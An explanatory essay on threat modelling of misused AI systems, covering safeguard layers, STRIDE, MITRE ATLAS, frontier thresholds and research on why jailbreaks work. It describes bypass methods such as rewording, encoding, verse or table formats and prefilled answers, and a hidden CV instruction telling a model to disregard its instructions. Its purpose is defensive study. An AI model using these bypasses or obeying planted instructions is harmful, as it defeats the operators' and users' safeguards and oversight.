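# Threat modelling of weaponised AI systems: deceptive requests, red teaming and threat intelligence

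## Restricted AI models and how they are misused

A restricted AI model is one whose developer limits what it will do. Most everyday chatbots and coding assistants are restricted. They will explain how a lock works or repair a spreadsheet, but they decline to help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's network. Developers set these limits with safeguards, which are any measures that keep a model from giving harmful help, whether through training, filtering, monitoring or access control.

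Developers need safeguards because a model's useful skills and its dangerous ones are largely the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, points out that a system that writes working code can also help to write malware. One that summarises scientific papers might help somebody plan an attack. Removing these skills is rarely practical. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, warns that removing all the related material from the training data would severely degrade a model for science, medicine and security work, and that a model can sometimes rebuild the missing knowledge from harmless pieces. Developers therefore mostly leave the skills in and restrict how they are used.

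Attackers try to get around a model's restrictions by disguising a request, lying about who is asking, or planting instructions in a document that the model will read. These simple tricks can work because of the form that rules take inside a language model.

### What a rule is to a language model

A large language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Software splits the prompt into tokens, and the model calculates how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one and adds it to the end. The model then repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The calculation depends on billions of numbers called weights. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets these during pre-training by adjusting them whenever the model gets an example wrong, across billions or trillions of examples. The pre-trained model has wide knowledge but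 no built-in safety rules. Developers then use post-training to teach it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

When an employee tries to open the payroll folder, ordinary software checks whether her account is on the list of those allowed to open it. Explaining why she needs access makes no difference. A language model has no such list, and its developer's rules exist as tendencies in the weights. These tendencies make a refusal the likely continuation of some texts and an answer the likely continuation of others, so changing the text can change the odds of a refusal.

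In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a model only predicts the next token and does not separate "instructions" from "data". The developer's rules, the user's question and the contents of an attached file all reach the model as one stretch of text, with no security boundary between them. Training can teach a model to give some parts of that text more weight, but he regards this as adding a distinction that the underlying technology does not have.

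The tendencies can still be strong. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that attacks that plant instructions in text a model reads succeeded less often as developers improved their training methods. But even a strong tendency sometimes fails, and an attacker can usually try again with different wording, whereas the payroll folder gives the same result on every attempt.

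### The layers of restriction

All developers of leading models combine training with other safeguards. They usually practise defence in depth, layering several imperfect measures so that an attacker has to get past all of them.

Refusal training comes first because it shapes the model itself. The developer collects example requests paired with refusals or safe answers, and trains the model to imitate those responses. Further training rewards the answers that human raters prefer, or that another AI system prefers when it applies a set of written principles. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current methods change the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capability. A model that refuses a blunt request may therefore comply when someone rephrases it, splits it into steps or sets it in another context. Anyone able to train the model further can sometimes undo the refusals with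 a few dozen harmful examples. Developers can train harder against each new trick, but the model then also refuses legitimate medical questions.

The next layer of restrictions comes from the operator, the company that builds a product on somebody else's model. The operator writes standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the software places before every conversation. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) gives a harmless example in which the system prompt tells the model to avoid content about real public figures, and a user asks for a homework essay about Taylor Swift. If the model gives the operator priority, it refuses. Researchers call this ranking of sources an instruction hierarchy. Developers train models to follow it, just as they train them to refuse, and it can fail in the same way. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that internally give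 too much weight to the user's request, so that an unsafe request overrides the operator's constraint. A system prompt therefore influences what a model does but does not guarantee it.

Classifiers are separate AI systems, usually smaller than the main model, that check the user's request, the model's answer or both, and block what looks dangerous. An attacker then has to find one text that gets past both systems, which is considerably harder than fooling one. But classifiers have the same kind of weakness as the main model, because they also learn their task from examples. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that they sometimes miss dangerous content and that users can trick them with unusual prompts. Classifiers that see only one request at a time can also miss a harmful job that someone divides into innocent-looking parts or spreads over several accounts, because there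 may be no single message that deserves blocking.

Account monitoring addresses that gap by looking at behaviour over time. The developer keeps records and searches them for patterns such as logins from unexpected places, suspicious sequences of automated calls and repeated attempts to get round a refusal. Anthropic, for instance, requires all traffic on its most capable models to be retained for 30 days, partly to find attacks that stretch across many requests. The developer may respond by ending a session, calling in a human reviewer or, in severe cases, contacting the police. Much of this happens after the model has answered, so monitoring shortens abuse more than it prevents it. It also means storing conversations that customers would rather keep private.

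The last layer controls who may use the model, and in which form. A developer can verify identities, release a new model to a small group before everyone else, or give vetted professionals a version with fewer restrictions. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, had the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the same arrangement.

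Access control is the layer most like the payroll folder, because an account either has permission or doesn't, however cleverly a request is worded. The same is true of limits on what the model can do, such as a sealed-off computing environment or a rule that a person must approve each payment. These checks cannot judge purpose, so they let in a vetted researcher with bad intentions or a thief who has a vetted researcher's password.

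Not every model has all five layers. A developer who publishes a model's weights for anyone to download gives up most of them, since whoever runs the copy decides whether to keep the classifier and the records. Safeguards also vary widely among models that stay on their developers' servers. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models. It found no reliable way past the safeguards of two of them and hundreds of ways past those of the other two.

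### Two senses of "weaponised"

People use the phrase "weaponised AI" for two situations that have little in common apart from the technology.

In one situation, the attacker is the user and the model is their tool. For example, a criminal opens an account and asks for help with malicious code, or for a hundred versions of a fraudulent email. The victim is outside the conversation and may never learn that a model was involved. All the layers above apply here, because the developer is trying to withhold help from the user.

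In the other, the attacker turns a deployed system against its owner. Suppose a firm gives an AI assistant access to its email and customer records, and a stranger sends a message containing instructions meant for the assistant. The user is innocent and may well be the victim. Refusal training helps less in this case because the planted instruction need not ask for anything a model would normally refuse. It might ask the assistant to forward a file, which is an ordinary office task but harmful if the file goes to the wrong person. David C compares the system to a "confusable deputy", a trusted assistant whom an outsider can persuade to use its powers on his behalf. The damage depends mainly on what powers the owner has granted.

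One attack can involve both senses, as when a criminal uses one company's model to write a message that misleads another company's assistant. Neither sense covers misalignment, in which a model does harm without an attacker because training gave it the wrong aims. Researchers treat misalignment as a separate problem, although some of the same defences, such as the sealed-off environment, help with both.

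### Terms that are easy to confuse

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what its safeguards should prevent. In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in content that an AI system reads while working for someone else. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the two by what gets overridden: in a jailbreak the user's instruction overrides the system's rules, and in prompt injection material fetched by a tool overrides the user's instruction. Some security writers use "injection" more broadly for any hostile text in a prompt, including text typed by the user, and add the word "indirect" when an outsider planted it. The narrow sense is more useful for defence because it separates cases where the user is the attacker from cases where the user needs protection.

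Jailbreaks also vary enormously. Some are bypasses that Anthropic calls minor, such as the one that preceded the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, while universal jailbreaks unlock a whole class of prohibited requests. Kumari points out in *Explained*, a November 2026 article for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, that a successful jailbreak is not in itself evidence that a company has been hacked or data stolen. The consequences depend on what the model can do and what it has access to.

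Developers consider dual use and uplift separately when deciding what to restrict. A capability is dual-use if it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Searching a program for security flaws is the standard example, since a defender who wants to repair a flaw and an intruder who wants to exploit it begin with the same search. Anthropic writes that, for the riskier tasks of this kind, the legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A model usually cannot check either, so attackers have a reason to lie about them.

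Uplift is what an attacker can do with a model beyond what he could do with the other tools available to him, such as a search engine, a textbook or a weaker model without restrictions. A model that recites a page from a public library book provides no uplift, even if the page is alarming. As comparable tools spread, the same answer provides less uplift. Uplift also depends on who is asking, because an explanation that greatly helps a beginner may be useless to an expert.

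Red teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs act as the attacker to find weaknesses. Only the authorisation and what happens to the findings distinguish it from a real attack. It is related to the older practice of penetration testing, in which a company hires specialists to break into its network. Many developers give their red teams as much access as they expect real attackers to have, or more, and the Frontier Model Forum likens this to penetration tests that start from a foothold inside the network. A penetration tester typically reports a flaw that an engineer can fix, whereas a red team that tests a model is often measuring a tendency. Its result may therefore be a rate, such as how many attempts out of a hundred succeeded with a given technique, and retraining may lower that rate without bringing it to zero.

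Threat intelligence is evidence about real attackers, collected and analysed so that defenders can act on it. It covers what attackers have done, whereas red teaming looks for what they could do. Neither can replace the other, because a weakness that a red team easily finds may never interest a criminal, and criminals also do damage with methods that red teams find too uninteresting to test. Threat intelligence also differs from account monitoring, which often supplies it. A strange login on one account becomes intelligence when an analyst connects it with other signals, works out who is behind them and what they want, and passes the finding to people who can use it.

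### Three cases

A thief who steals a customer's password and uses the account to translate letters and tidy up code has defeated access control, and account monitoring is the layer most likely to catch him. He hasn't jailbroken the model, because it would do these tasks for anybody and no prompt has made it do what its safeguards should prevent. He hasn't used prompt injection either. Whether he has weaponised the model depends on what the letters are for. His uplift is probably small, as he could have opened his own account. But if the password belongs to a vetted professional with access to a less restricted version, the thief may gain a great deal of uplift, and a defender who counts only jailbreaks would miss this more serious theft.

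Specialists disagree about how to classify system prompt extraction, in which a user coaxes a product into revealing a system prompt that the operator had told it to keep secret. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) groups this with jailbreaks and prompt injection because all three can be failures of the instruction hierarchy, in which the model does something that conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. That seems right about the mechanism, but it would mislead about the harm, because a system prompt often contains only routine instructions about tone and formatting. Anthropic excludes such extraction from its scheme for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks, and it publishes its own system prompts. Under the definition above, extraction is a jailbreak only if keeping the prompt secret was protecting against harmful help, which is seldom the case. Extraction can still hurt an operator who carelessly put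 confidential information in the prompt.

David C's example of a document with hidden orders involves a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. One candidate adds invisible text to his CV, telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve him for interview. This is a simple form of prompt injection, in which an outsider turns the recruiter's own system against her. The candidate has no account and never interacts with the system directly. A classifier that looks for dangerous content would have nothing to detect, because approving CVs is what the recruiter built the system to do. If a user instead uploads a file containing the same hidden text to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse, he is attempting a jailbreak, because no outsider is involved.

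## What a threat model of an AI system contains

A threat model is a structured account of who might attack a system, what they want, how they could get it and what would happen if they succeeded. Engineers prefer to write one while still designing a product, when changes are easy to make. An August 2026 opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine builds on four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of good practice. The questions are what the team is building, what could go wrong, how the team will respond, and whether the response was good enough.

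In a threat model, the team sets out what it is protecting, from whom, how an attacker could reach it, what a successful attack would cause, and how to respond. For example, a recruiter whose system scores CVs wants to protect the honesty of her shortlist. The attacker is a candidate, and his route is the CV. If he succeeds, a weak applicant gets an interview and wastes an hour of her time. She can respond by stripping out invisible text before the model reads the file, and by deciding for herself whom to invite. If the system could also issue contracts, the attacker and his route would be the same, but the consequence would justify spending much more money on the response.

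Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to begin with the assets, including easily forgotten ones such as users' trust and the integrity of the instructions a model receives. It also recommends deciding early which actions the system should never take, whatever the benefit.

### STRIDE, category by category

Many engineers work out what could go wrong using a checklist called STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created in 1999 and Microsoft later popularised. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* explains the procedure. A team draws a diagram of how data moves through the system, then checks whether any of the six threats applies to each element, such as a database or a login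 page. Each threat has a matching type of security control, which helps the team choose a fix.

Microsoft defines spoofing as obtaining and using another user's login details. Stronger authentication helps stop a thief who has a vetted researcher's password. A user who falsely tells a chatbot that she is a nurse isn't spoofing under this definition, but she may still get an answer that the model would refuse a stranger. Authentication won't prevent this because it doesn't check whether her claim is true.

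Tampering means maliciously modifying data. An intruder who edits a firm's stored documents to mislead its assistant is tampering, but the job candidate isn't, because he wrote his own CV and submitted it in the normal way. A check for changes made to the file since he saved it would find none.

Repudiation occurs when a user denies an action and nobody can prove otherwise. AI assistants make these disputes harder to settle. A log may show that the assistant sent an email from an employee's account, but not whether the employee asked for it or a planted instruction triggered the email. Microsoft therefore recommends logging prompts and context, and recording when untrusted data influenced an output.

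Information disclosure is the exposure of information to people who should not have it, such as when an assistant shows one customer another customer's records. But a model that helps a criminal write malware may disclose nothing confidential, since much of its training text is public. The malware harms someone outside the system, who does not appear in the diagram.

Denial of service means making a system unavailable to its legitimate users, and it applies to AI with little change. An attacker can overload a model with long requests, much as they would overload a web server.

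Elevation of privilege happens when an unprivileged user gains privileged access. Prompt injection can have that effect, because a stranger may be able to send an email that directs an assistant with access to the customer database. But nobody's permissions change, so a tool that checks for altered permissions would not detect the attack. Jailbreaks fit this category even less well, because the user was always allowed to type any prompt and has the same rights afterwards.

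Most of these mismatches arise because the weakness is learned behaviour and because the attacker may be an authorised user. Kohnfelder and Garg's method suits software that behaves the same way every time, which lets engineers show that a repair has worked. Infosecurity Magazine argues that with a language model, engineers can offer only statistical assurances with a wide margin of uncertainty.

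STRIDE is still useful, because much of an AI product is ordinary software. *U.S. and Allies Release "Careful Adoption" Guidance for Agentic AI* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the US and allied governments advise organisations to handle the security risks of AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text, within established cybersecurity frameworks. A team can also make STRIDE fit better by changing how its threat model represents the AI model. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), from the security firm NCC Group, recommends treating the AI model as a potential attacker and denying it access to anything an attacker should not reach. Elevation of privilege then becomes a practical question again, because the team has to consider what the AI model could do with its permissions if it followed the wrong instructions.

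### Microsoft's ontology

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, set out the scheme that Microsoft's AI red team uses to describe attacks. They call it an ontology, meaning a list of parts and the relations between them. It has five main parts:

- The system is the whole product under test, including the software around the model.
- The actor is the person whom the red team imitates.
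- The tactics, techniques and procedures describe the attack at three levels of detail. A tactic is a stage such as reconnaissance, a technique is a method such as a jailbreak, and a procedure is the exact series of steps.
- The weakness is whatever makes the attack possible.
- The impact is what happens as a result.

In one example, the system is an assistant that summarises a user's email. The actor is a scammer who sends a message with hidden instructions to include a malicious link in the summary. The weakness is that the model has difficulty telling the developer's instructions from the contents of a message. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware.

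Separating weakness from impact helps because similar-looking products can need different repairs. In one operation, the red team connected a language model to speech software and found that the system could carry out telephone scams automatically. The weakness was insufficient safety training, which only further work on the model or its safeguards could address. In another operation, the team found that an attacker could reach internal resources by uploading a malicious file to an application that used AI to process video. The weakness was an outdated video component, which engineers updated and isolated from the network without retraining a model. STRIDE would have suited this second product well.

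The actor in this scheme need not be hostile. The red team has also played a person in distress who confides in a chatbot, and an ordinary user who asks an image generator for a picture of a boss and a secretary. A threat model that lists only attackers would miss these cases. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse for harmful content to reach an innocent user than for an attacker to extract the same content.

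### MITRE ATLAS

Where it can, Microsoft's red team labels its techniques with entries from two public catalogues kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. ATT&CK covers cyberattacks in general, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. ATLAS groups techniques under the tactics they serve, and includes case studies and mitigations. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) counted 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in the September 2025 version. An undated page from EC-Council, which trains and certifies security professionals, lists 16 tactics, 170 techniques (probably including sub-techniques), 35 mitigations and 57 case studies.

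Much of the recent growth in MITRE ATLAS concerns language models and agents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now releases updates monthly and lets users filter techniques by maturity, meaning the level of evidence behind their use. A technique that MITRE grades as "feasible" has worked in a research or academic setting. A firm with a limited budget may reasonably deal with such a technique after those that have already caused real incidents.

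Shared names let a red team, a software supplier and an incident investigator compare findings, but people may still apply the names differently. ATLAS has separate entries for prompt injection and jailbreaks, but Bullwinkel and colleagues use the prompt injection entry for a user who uploads an image with malicious instructions written on it, which is a jailbreak under the narrow definition.

Analysts can also use ATLAS to look for steps that many attacks share. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) mapped threats to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight, and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one of these techniques closes several attack routes.

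ATLAS is most detailed on methods of attack. In November, the US standards agency NIST (2026) opened for comment a draft taxonomy that also classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. A firm cannot tell from either catalogue alone which entries matter to it, because that depends on what the firm owns and who wants it.

### Capability thresholds in frontier frameworks

A firm that deploys an assistant can build its threat model around its own property, but the developer of the underlying model has to consider everyone a user might attack with it. Leading developers do this in frontier frameworks, which are published documents that describe how they intend to manage the most severe risks.

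The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains that developers typically use two thresholds in sequence. An enabling capability threshold marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released the model without additional safeguards. When a model crosses it, the developer strengthens the safeguards and applies an acceptable deployment threshold to decide whether they reduce the risk enough for release. This "if-then" structure lets a company plan for abilities that no model yet has, without adding safeguards before they are needed.

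The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the cyber thresholds of six member companies as of January 2026. Developers could base thresholds on training compute, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or on risk itself, which is what they care about but is very hard to estimate reliably. Five of the six companies define thresholds by capability as a compromise, while Meta defines them by outcome.

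The definitions mostly centre on two abilities: helping people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and running an entire attack without human involvement. A model meets Amazon's threshold if it helps a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive work, to discover and exploit valuable new vulnerabilities. Meta's thresholds include the automated compromise of a company-sized network that follows best security practice. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, and its "Critical" level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-defended systems without human help. Nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-days as a major warning sign.

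These thresholds leave developers plenty of discretion. Several refer to "significant" or "meaningful" uplift, which has no agreed measure, and no single test can show that a model has crossed the threshold. The frameworks also concentrate on low-skilled attackers. The Forum notes that they generally set no thresholds for highly skilled and well-resourced groups, even though those groups may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's top level is a partial exception, because it covers help that lets an expert attacker develop new strategies against hardened targets.

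### A coding assistant with access to code and email

Suppose a software firm gives its developers an AI assistant. The assistant can read and change the repository, the firm's shared store of code, and can read and send email on a developer's behalf. The firm wants to protect its source code, some passwords that developers have left in the repository, and the software it delivers to customers. The table compares three possible attackers, and its last row gives the safeguard needed against each.

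| | Novice criminal | Dishonest employee | State service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Passwords to sell | Source code to take to a competitor | Long-term hidden access to the firm's customers |
| Access | None, but can email the staff | An authorised account | None at first, but has time and money to gain some |
| Alternative tools | Ready-made fraud kits, unrestricted models | Copying by hand any files he may open | Its own experts, software and models |
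| Entry point | An email that the assistant reads | The assistant's ordinary prompt box | Outside code or documentation that the firm relies on |
| Likely weakness | The assistant treats text in the email as an instruction | The assistant can open files that he cannot | Developers accept the assistant's changes with little checking |
| Impact | Stolen passwords and further break-ins | Lost trade secrets | Compromised software on customers' machines |
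| Main safeguard | A person approves email to outside addresses; no passwords in the repository | The assistant gets only the permissions of the person using it; alerts for bulk copying | A second person reviews every code change; checks on outside code |

Refusal training does not appear in the last row because reading code and sending email are the assistant's job. The main safeguards are human checks and limits on what the assistant can do. Both work even when the model misidentifies who is giving it instructions.

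How much each safeguard is worth depends on what other tools the attacker has. If the employee can already open every file, the assistant only saves him time, and the firm should worry about his access in general. If the assistant has wider permissions than he does, it gives him access he could not otherwise get. The state service would probably look for another way in if the firm closed this one, but reviewing every code change is still worthwhile because it also guards against some of those other ways, including a bribed developer.

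The firm also has to decide what to fix first. Risk managers have traditionally multiplied impact by likelihood, but Microsoft warns that this makes severe risks too easy to dismiss. In a product used worldwide, a one-in-a-million failure may occur thousands of times a day. Microsoft suggests setting priorities by impact and using likelihood to choose the type of response. Fraudulent emails arrive constantly, so the firm needs to block outgoing messages automatically until someone approves them. An attack by a state service may never come, but its impact would be severe enough to justify slow human review.

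Now suppose the firm adds a web browser so that the assistant can look up documentation. Microsoft observes that AI systems often fail at the boundaries between components, and that new tools enlarge the "blast radius", or how far the damage from one failure can spread. The criminal no longer has to email anyone, because he can plant instructions on a public page that the assistant might visit. The browser also creates a second route for stealing data, since a request to a website can carry information. Approval of outgoing email, previously a good safeguard, now covers only one of the two routes. The employee can send code to his own site, and the state service can try to corrupt a reference site that the firm's developers trust.

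The firm therefore has to revise all three columns. It could restrict the browser to a list of approved sites, or give the browsing to a separate assistant that has no access to the repository or email. The list would give little protection if the state service compromised an approved site, so the firm would still have to review code changes.

### Starting from the attacker's bottleneck

Some threat modellers assess a restricted model by starting from the attacker's bottleneck, the step he cannot manage with the tools he already has, rather than from the worst thing anyone has persuaded the model to write. For example, a novice might be able to download working malware but get lost once he is inside a network. The model may stop him by refusing to guide him through the network, but a refusal to write malware would barely inconvenience him.

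The Frontier Model Forum recommends a version of this approach, in which developers work out which steps are hardest for attackers and focus their safety resources on withholding help with those. It also describes bottleneck assessments, in which testers check whether a model performs certain tasks significantly better than other available resources. The tasks include planning an attack, discovering a zero-day vulnerability, developing complex malware, extending access within a system and attacking a hardened target without human help. Concentrating on such tasks also spares legitimate users some unnecessary refusals.

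A threat model should start with impacts rather than the bottleneck, because a team cannot identify a bottleneck until it knows what the attacker is trying to bring about. Bullwinkel and colleagues begin with possible impacts and work backwards to the paths an attacker could take, and the Forum likewise says that threat modelling typically begins with the most severe outcomes. A hospital losing its computers for a week is an impact, whereas a page of malicious code is an output that may never cause harm. The claim about starting with the bottleneck is still sound as a rule for choosing where along the path to put safeguards, and the worst output is indeed the wrong starting point.

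The rule also suits some attackers better than others. The dishonest employee may have no bottleneck at all if he can already open the files he wants. A state service has experts for every step, but a model may help it work faster or attack more targets at once. A test of single tasks could miss these gains. The Forum leaves open how to count uplift that is small for each novice but large across thousands.

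Bottlenecks also move as capabilities grow. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) contains Anthropic's summary of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of attackers whom Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Their use of AI shifted from getting into networks towards work inside them, which had previously required technical knowledge. The example of the novice who gets lost inside a network may therefore already be out of date. The percentages may not hold for attackers in general, because Anthropic used its own risk scores and chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, but the shift is what we would expect if the objection is right.

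If each developer measures only what its own model adds to existing tools, every release may appear to add little risk while the total risk keeps rising. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". A developer can avoid it by comparing its model with the tools available at a fixed date, such as 2023, but may then hold itself to a standard that its competitors ignore.

The objection does not defeat the approach, but it means that every bottleneck in a threat model should have a date and a reason. Developers can set thresholds below the dangerous level so that precautions begin before a model reaches it, as several frameworks already do. Some limits should not depend on bottlenecks. For example, the firm with the coding assistant should require a person's approval before any software goes to customers, whoever the attacker is and whatever tools they have. The firm should review its entries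 for the novice criminal more often, because someone may publish a more capable free model that makes them obsolete even if the firm changes nothing.

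## Why a reworded request can get past a restriction

A threat model can list rewording a request as a possible attack. To stop it, a defender also has to know why the rewording works, because it can succeed for several reasons that require different fixes.

Suppose a library runs a chat assistant that can answer questions about thousands of novels. The library has trained it never to reveal how a novel ends, and a small classifier checks every question and answer for spoilers. A reader asks who the thief is in a detective story, and the assistant refuses to say. She asks again in different words, and the assistant tells her the thief is the gardener.

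A reader who rewords a question about a novel's ending has used a semantic trick if the new question still asks for the ending, the assistant still understands it, and a safeguard misses it because its form has changed. A question about the setting would not count, because the assistant would do nothing wrong by answering it. Neither would a question too garbled for the assistant to follow, because the reader would learn nothing. Falsely claiming to be the novel's editor is a different tactic, because it changes the supposed facts and leaves the form of the request alone.

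### Families of rewording

The reader could translate the question into Portuguese, or encode it by replacing letters with symbols using a rule the assistant knows. She could ask euphemistically whose luck runs out. She could also request a literary form, such as a ballad about the whole plot, or an unusual format, such as a table with a row for each chapter.

Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) sort single-message jailbreaks into four families in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. They wrote the taxonomy for MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks.

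- Perturbation changes the surface of a request but keeps its meaning, by anything from altered spelling to a full paraphrase.
- Encoding Abuse hides a request in a code or a rigid format.
- Overt Carriers openly tell the model to drop its rules or play a character.
- Composition & Ordering depends on how the parts of a message fit together, for example when harmless text surrounds a harmful core.

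Euphemism falls under Perturbation, while codes and odd formats fall under Encoding Abuse. A ballad could arguably go in more than one family, but the taxonomy allows each prompt only one category, so the labeller must decide which mechanism dominates. Translation is harder to place because Maple and colleagues list it among the major types that a taxonomy should cover, yet leave multilingual attacks out of this version. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues write in *Guarding the Guardrails* that existing defences also lack coverage across languages.

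The taxonomy also separates attacks from hazards, the kinds of harm that may result. In the library, a coded question is an attack, and the spoiled ending it may lead to is a hazard. A tester who records only hazards will know that the assistant spoiled twelve novels but not what to fix. She may also think a model has improved when only the mix of attacks in the test has changed. MLCommons stresses that it has not released a benchmark with the taxonomy. Maple and colleagues held back comparative results because they had not yet checked how reliably the automatic judges score each type of attack.

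### Training to help competes with training to refuse

Researchers still use two explanations for jailbreaks that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *Jailbroken*. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals usually agree, but an attacker can word a harmful request so that refusing it would conflict with the other two.

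A reader asks for a ballad with one verse per chapter, and the first nine verses reveal nothing. Training has rewarded the assistant for completing requests in the form the user wants. Refusing to write the tenth verse would go against the reader's instructions, and a refusal is also an unlikely continuation of a ballad.

Wei and colleagues checked that the conflict itself mattered. GPT-4 complied with a quarter of 32 harmful requests when they added instructions that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal, and with none when they reversed those instructions. Both versions added text, so the extra text alone could not explain the result.

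Wei and colleagues traced the conflict to the training objective. InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, lost reward during safety training if it drifted too far from the pre-trained model, so safety always had to be balanced against staying close to that model. A larger model trained in the same way would have the same problem. They suggested that developers might have to teach human values from pre-training onwards, which is a far bigger job than adding refusals at the end.

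The library probably can't fix its assistant just by making it less eager to please, though that would be a simpler repair. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) tested this approach on three Qwen3.5 models by adjusting internal features linked to sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. The models became less sycophantic, but they did not consistently refuse more harmful requests, and random adjustments sometimes did as well or better. The method was more useful when further training had made the models sycophantic and weakened their refusals under pressure from a user, because selected adjustments restored those refusals. Sycophancy is only one part of helpfulness, so these results don't rule out the competing-objectives explanation.

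### Safety training covers fewer kinds of text

Wei and colleagues call their other explanation mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model acquires skills that its safety training doesn't cover. The library may have trained its assistant on thousands of refusals, nearly all of them answers to plain questions in English. But the assistant also learned Portuguese and some simple codes during pre-training. When the reader uses one of these, the assistant can interpret her question, but its safety training included few or no examples of refusing anything like it.

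Adding Portuguese and coded questions to the safety training helps with the forms of request that the library thinks of, but it can miss others. Claude v1.3, one of the models in the 2023 tests, refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them. Yet for every request in the main test set, at least one of the other attacks worked on it. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* notes that any finite set of training examples leaves some requests unseen.

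The two explanations overlap in practice. A ballad puts helpfulness in conflict with refusal, and safety training may also have covered the form poorly. The strongest attacks in *Jailbroken* exploited both weaknesses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines the two explanations according to the domains of language that training covers, but describes the specific reasons for failure as "insufficiently understood".

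### Refusal may depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied which part of an answer safety training affects. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model, began its answers to 96.1% of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but when the researchers made its answers begin with a short refusal, that rate fell to as little as 2.1%. Even without safety training, the model had learned that text beginning with a refusal rarely goes on to comply.

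Safety training can therefore take a shortcut by changing only the opening of an answer. Qi and colleagues compared models with and without safety training token by token, using KL divergence. If P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the two models give to a possible next token x, the divergence is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all possible tokens. It is zero when the models make identical predictions. On harmful answers, it was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so the two models behaved much alike once an answer was under way. As the researchers supplied more of the beginning of a harmful answer themselves, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

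Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment and attribute it to the training data. People who write example refusals don't naturally begin with half a harmful answer and then stop. A model that always refuses from the first word also never produces the harmful openings from which it could learn to recover.

In the library, a request for a table exploits this weakness. The answer opens with a heading and a row for chapter one, so by the time the assistant reaches the ending, it is past the point where it would normally refuse. Qi and colleagues propose training on answers that go wrong and then recover. The library would write examples in which the assistant fills in nine rows, begins the tenth and then declines to finish. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, this kind of training often made models more robust to several common attacks.

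*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the difference between harmful and harmless answers becomes clearer in a model's internal calculations as the answer gets longer. The difference is clearest when, partway through the answer, software inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A model may therefore fail to refuse a request even though it can recognise that its answer is harmful, and a developer could use the marker to make it reconsider before it finishes.

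*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats shallow alignment as the normal state of current models, citing research from 2024. Its fix keeps the safety decision early but makes it explicit by having the model write an assessment of the request and a decision before it answers. The library's assistant would first have to decide whether the reader is asking for an ending, so the form of the answer would matter less.

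### A model can recognise harm and still comply

The explanations so far leave open whether a tricked model has failed to notice what the request is about. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) investigated this in three open models with seven or eight billion weights. It examined their hidden states, the lists of numbers a model calculates at each token. At the end of the user's request, the hidden states clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, after the formatting that closes the user's turn, they clustered mainly by whether the model was going to refuse.

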